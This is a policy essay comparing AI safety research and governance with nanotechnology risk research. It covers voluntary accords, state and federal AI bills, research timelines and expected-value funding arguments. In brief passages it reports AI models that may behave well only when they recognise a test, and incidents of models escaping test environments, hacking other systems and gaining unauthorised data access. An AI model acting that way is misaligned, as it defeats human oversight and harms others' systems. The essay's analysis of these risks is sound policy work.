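In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) treat the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a warning. They argue that a divided field missed a chance to win political support for responsible development, and that AI researchers could repeat the mistake if those who worry about present harms fight those who worry about future ones. They contrast this with the biologists who agreed on standards for gene-splicing at Asilomar in 1975, and with the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences helped bring about a 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology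 is the weakest of their three cases, because within weeks of the quarrel's appearance in print, Congress passed a law that included societal research. The division did not stop politicians from acting, though it may have affected which risks they took seriously.

### What an analogy must share

RAND, an American research institute, has pointed out that people already use analogies to justify ways of governing AI. Its study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that the best match depends on the kind of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one might suit it. Dangerous AI that is easy to obtain is closer to genetic engineering, and AI with minimal risks is closer to the internet.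 Someone who chooses an analogy before working out which kind of AI it must fit can therefore justify almost any policy.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar, because it can supply concepts, identify failed policies to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

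The nanotechnology record can support a forecast about AI only if whatever caused the outcome then is also at work now. The resemblance between grey goo and runaway AI does not help predict whether a regulator will use a study. The voluntary reporting schemes are more informative, because few companies replied when they faced no penalty for staying silent. AI companies asked for data on the same terms will probably respond similarly, unless they have some other reason to answer.

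Nanotechnology is also useful because conditions varied within it. The European Food Safety Authority had to give an opinion on titanium dioxide, and a British funder had to choose topics for a call, whereas no official had to respond to the American citizens. The different results are some evidence that it matters whether someone needs a finding to make a decision. They are not evidence about conditions that never varied in nanotechnology. For example, they can't show how safety research fares when the thing being tested can recognise the test, because no nanomaterial could do so.

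### Where AI differs

About 2,000 companies worked on nanotechnology in 2010. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only six signed the White House's AI accord of September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Several of them employ their own safety researchers, so findings can reach developers more directly. This should make research more influential, and a few companies can also agree on a safeguard more easily, as the main DNA suppliers did. But concentration also lets companies control what outsiders see. Evaluators cannot buy an unreleased model to test, as toxicologists often can with nanotubes.

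AI developers can also build a safety method into the product. Nanotube toxicology protected workers mainly through ventilation and masks, which each factory had to buy and maintain. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human feedback, every user received the result. Safety research can therefore have larger and faster effects in AI than it did in nanotechnology, at least for methods that companies want to use anyway.

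The same example shows how safety work can make AI more capable, whereas toxicology never did this for nanotubes. AI safety funding is therefore more likely to shape the technology, but less certain to make it safer. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of a technology race, in which investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Suppose a company will not release a system that has more than a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its new system has a 20% chance, so it plans to wait until further work has reduced that to 2%. A new safety method then cuts the chance to 8% immediately, and the company releases the system. The method worked, but because the company released the system earlier, the world faces an 8% risk instead of a 2% one. This outcome depends on the company following a fixed threshold and being willing to wait,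 and a company with close rivals may not be willing.

The lack of an equivalent to TSCA, by contrast, tends to reduce the influence of AI safety funding. The EPA already had the power to review new chemicals when toxicologists began testing nanotubes, whereas AI researchers had no such regulator to report to. That gap has begun to close. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's 2025 law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

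They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. This is Collingridge's dilemma over a much shorter period. California responded with a law meant to produce evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials gain powers to verify the companies' claims. Researchers and officials are closely connected, since one of the report's writers now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Others have moved to Anthropic and to the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge but make independence harder to judge.

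Loss of human control over AI has no counterpart in nanotoxicology. A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a chemical. People might also be unable to reverse the harm, in which case governments could not learn from the first disaster as they did with asbestos. These problems make useful findings more valuable but also harder to obtain.

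On the other hand, warning signs in AI can appear quickly. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years to develop, but Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Politicians never saw comparable incidents with nanotechnology, so legislation on AI should be easier to start.

### How quickly research would have to work

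NIOSH recommended its nanotube limit in 2013, about 13 years after President Clinton announced the NNI in January 2000. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. At that pace, 13 years would cover more than five generations of models. The pace has since quickened, and METR was assessing GPT-5.6 Sol ten months after GPT-5 came out. A standard that took as long as the nanotube limit would be useless if it applied only to the model that prompted it.

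Most funders care less about any one model than about when AI might become powerful enough to escape human control. In 2021 Stix and Maas cited researchers who expected some form of human-level AI within five decades. Prominent forecasts in 2026 give much earlier dates, ranging from two or three years away to about 2040.

Suppose the chance that such a system arrives is the same every year, and forecasters give it a 50% chance of arriving within *m* years. Research that needs *L* years to have an effect will then do so before the system arrives with probability 2^(−*L*/*m*). The table applies this formula to some earlier cases, as if similar work began now.

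| Earlier case | Approximate years taken | Chance of arriving first if *m* = 3 | Chance if *m* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic, from start to findings | 0.2 | 95% | 99% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, from METR's beginnings to Anthropic's first policy | 1.5 | 71% | 93% |
| The same tests, to California's law | 3.5 | 45% | 84% |
| Learning from human feedback, from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT | 5.4 | 29% | 77% |
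| Nanotube toxicology, from the first animal tests to EPA rules | 6 | 25% | 74% |
| The NNI, from its announcement to the nanotube limit | 13 | 5% | 53% |

These cases include only research that was eventually used, so a typical project would do worse. Projects already under way, however, have less time left to run. AI may also speed up research. Scientists' skill cannot shorten a two-year rat study, but an experiment on an AI model may take hours. Hearings, negotiations and staff recruitment are harder to speed up.

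If the shorter forecast is right, the best prospects are tests of current models, methods for monitoring AI agents as they work and better security, provided that a company or regulator is ready to adopt them. Legal drafting can also arrive in time if a bill is already moving. A new branch of theory, or an academic centre with ten years of grants like Arizona State's, depends much more on the longer forecast being right. A funder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely would give a 13-year project about a 29% chance of arriving first, compared with 97% for an 11-week assessment. The 13-year project would need more than three times the benefit per dollar to be equally attractive.

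In a study of the atomic bomb, which Hatz summarises, Toby Ord rejected the idea of postponing safety research until developers know what the most powerful systems will look like. Soviet spies obtained the bomb's secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. If the ideas behind advanced AI leaked at a similar rate, rivals would stay close behind the leader, who would have little time for safety work at the end of development.

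### Five conditional predictions

Safety findings will affect AI releases if a regulator must decide whether a company may release a model. If nobody has to make that decision, findings that would delay a valuable product will mostly remain advice. The EPA and the European Food Safety Authority both acted on incomplete evidence because the law gave them a decision to make. Employers were free to ignore NIOSH's nanotube limit, and little evidence shows how much it changed their factories. This difference should be smaller in AI, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under a policy that no law required.

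Evaluators that a company invites in will probably change its habits more than its goals. The social scientists in the STIR studies changed some safety habits and techniques, but rarely a laboratory's goals. METR's staff have more influence than the social scientists did because they understand the technology and publish their judgements, but they also depend on the company for access. Such evaluations are more likely to lead to better monitoring and more careful risk reports than to a cancelled training run.

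A third prediction is that companies will keep the cheap parts of a voluntary promise more reliably than the expensive parts. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) reviewed eleven public and private schemes that did not rely on binding rules. In the EPA's voluntary scheme, companies were much more willing to send existing data than to develop new data. The White House accord offers an early test of whether the same holds for AI.

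According to Stan, the accord gives each of the six companies until December 31, 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each company is supposed to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because they are famous and under presidential scrutiny, they can't ignore a deadline as quietly as a small nanomaterial maker could. Most will probably make the appointments, but they would have more to lose by publishing an auditor's unwelcome findings.

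Safety methods that improve a product will probably spread without a law, while those that make it slower or less profitable will usually need a law or a serious incident. No manufacturer is known to have redesigned a commercial nanotube in response to toxicology research. In AI, safety methods improve the product more often because customers want a model that follows instructions. Training on human feedback spread for that reason, so its success is weak evidence that companies would adopt a method that makes a model refuse profitable work.

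The last prediction is that safety funding will fall when public attention moves elsewhere, unless a law or a long-term commitment protects it. Nanotechnology's responsible-development budget has no legal minimum and faces a steep cut in the 2026 request, whereas a legal minimum still protects the genome programme's ethics research. Philanthropists who chose AI safety for its own sake may fund it more steadily than agencies with other missions. However, one foundation provides so much of the money that a change in its strategy could cut the field's budget sharply.

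The percentages below are judgements, since there are too few comparable technologies to calculate them.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that would delay a product change practice mainly when a regulator must use them | 80% | By the end of 2028, three leading developers each delay a major release by at least three months because of an outside finding, with no legal duty to do so |
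| Invited evaluators change habits more than goals | 75% | By the end of 2028, two companies cancel or redirect a major training run and give an embedded assessment as the main reason |
| The accord's signatories make appointments but publish few unfavourable findings | 70% | Fewer than four have hired an auditor by March 2027, or at least four publish full reports that their auditors control by the end of 2027 |
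| Without a law or an incident, safety methods spread quickly only if they help the product | 80% | By the end of 2028, most leading developers adopt a method that clearly reduces revenue or performance, with neither pressure present |
| Unprotected safety funding falls when attention does | 60% | Philanthropic and government funding keeps its value after inflation through three years with no new law and no major incident |

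### Will Congress create a user for the findings?

The first prediction may soon be tested in Washington. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

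| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who would test models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

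The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would require someone to assess a model and make a decision based on the safety findings. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model but give it no binding standards to apply, so the regulator might not act on worrying results. Similarly, OSHA has long had the power to set an exposure limit for nanotubes but has never done so.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

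A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Officials would see the findings, but tracking a capability does not oblige anyone to act on it. The first prediction implies that the bill would change little by itself.

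Researchers have clearly influenced these proposals. Senator Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), describes four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, and calls independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. Evaluators had argued for such access. Incidents seem to have had more influence on when the proposals appeared. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, and Beyer cites both recent incidents and experts' warnings.

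The bills are still unlikely to become law soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

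The next Congress will have Democratic leaders, who may be more receptive, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. The president, who has so far relied on voluntary commitments, would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Even popular bills can fail, as the 2008 bill to renew the nanotechnology programme did in the Senate. The chance that Congress creates a regulator with power to block models by the end of 2027 seems to be around one in four, higher than it was before the incidents.

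Delay would matter even if a bill passed. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those provisions would begin around January 2029, six or seven years after METR started testing models. That would be about as quick as the EPA's rules on nanotubes, which came six years after the first animal tests. But on the three-year forecast, there is nearly a 40% chance that AI capable of escaping human control would arrive before the provisions took effect.

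### Is early funding worthwhile if it will probably fail?

Research with a low chance of success can still be a good investment if the possible loss is large enough. The expected benefit of a safety programme that costs $1 billion is *s* × *t* × *r* × *D*, where *s* is the chance that its findings change an important decision, *t* is the chance that they arrive in time, *r* is the resulting reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and *D* is the cost of the catastrophe.

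Suppose *s* is 10% and *r* is a tenth of a percentage point (0.001). Set *D* at $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year's output of the world economy. Then the benefit is:

0.10 × *t* × 0.001 × $100 trillion = *t* × $10 billion

Under the shorter forecast, research as quick as METR's assessment has a *t* of 95% and an expected benefit of $9.5 billion, far above its cost. Research as slow as the nanotube limit has a *t* of 5% and an expected benefit of $0.5 billion, less than its cost. Under the longer forecast, the slow programme's expected benefit rises to about $5.3 billion. In every case the programme would fail at least nine times out of ten, so a funder could make a good decision and still see no benefit.

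This is the main argument for early funding, and it does not depend on nanotechnology's risk research having succeeded. It also leaves out the value of the lives lost in a catastrophe. People who think AI could kill everyone would set *D* far higher and fund even quite slow research.

This calculation relies on numbers that nobody knows. The nanotechnology record shows that decision-makers often use research, but not how often it changes their decisions, so *s* could easily be 1% instead of 10%. Someone could justify almost any project this way by pairing a tiny probability with an enormous loss. The calculation also compares the programme with doing nothing, although the same $1 billion might do more good if spent on inspectors or computer security.

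Safety work can also backfire, which is a more serious problem. If the programme has a chance *b* of raising the risk by the same amount, the benefit becomes (*s* − *b*) × *t* × *r* × *D*. With *b* at 9%, the quick programme's benefit falls from $9.5 billion to $0.95 billion, slightly less than it costs. At 12%, the programme causes $1.9 billion of expected harm, not counting its cost. A larger *D* does not help, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. A funder who expects catastrophe therefore has more reason than other funders to ask whether a particular project would mainly help companies release stronger models sooner.

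The argument for early funding is strongest for work that adds little to AI capabilities and that someone is already waiting to use. This could include independent tests to inform a regulator's decision, or training for the officials who will read the results.
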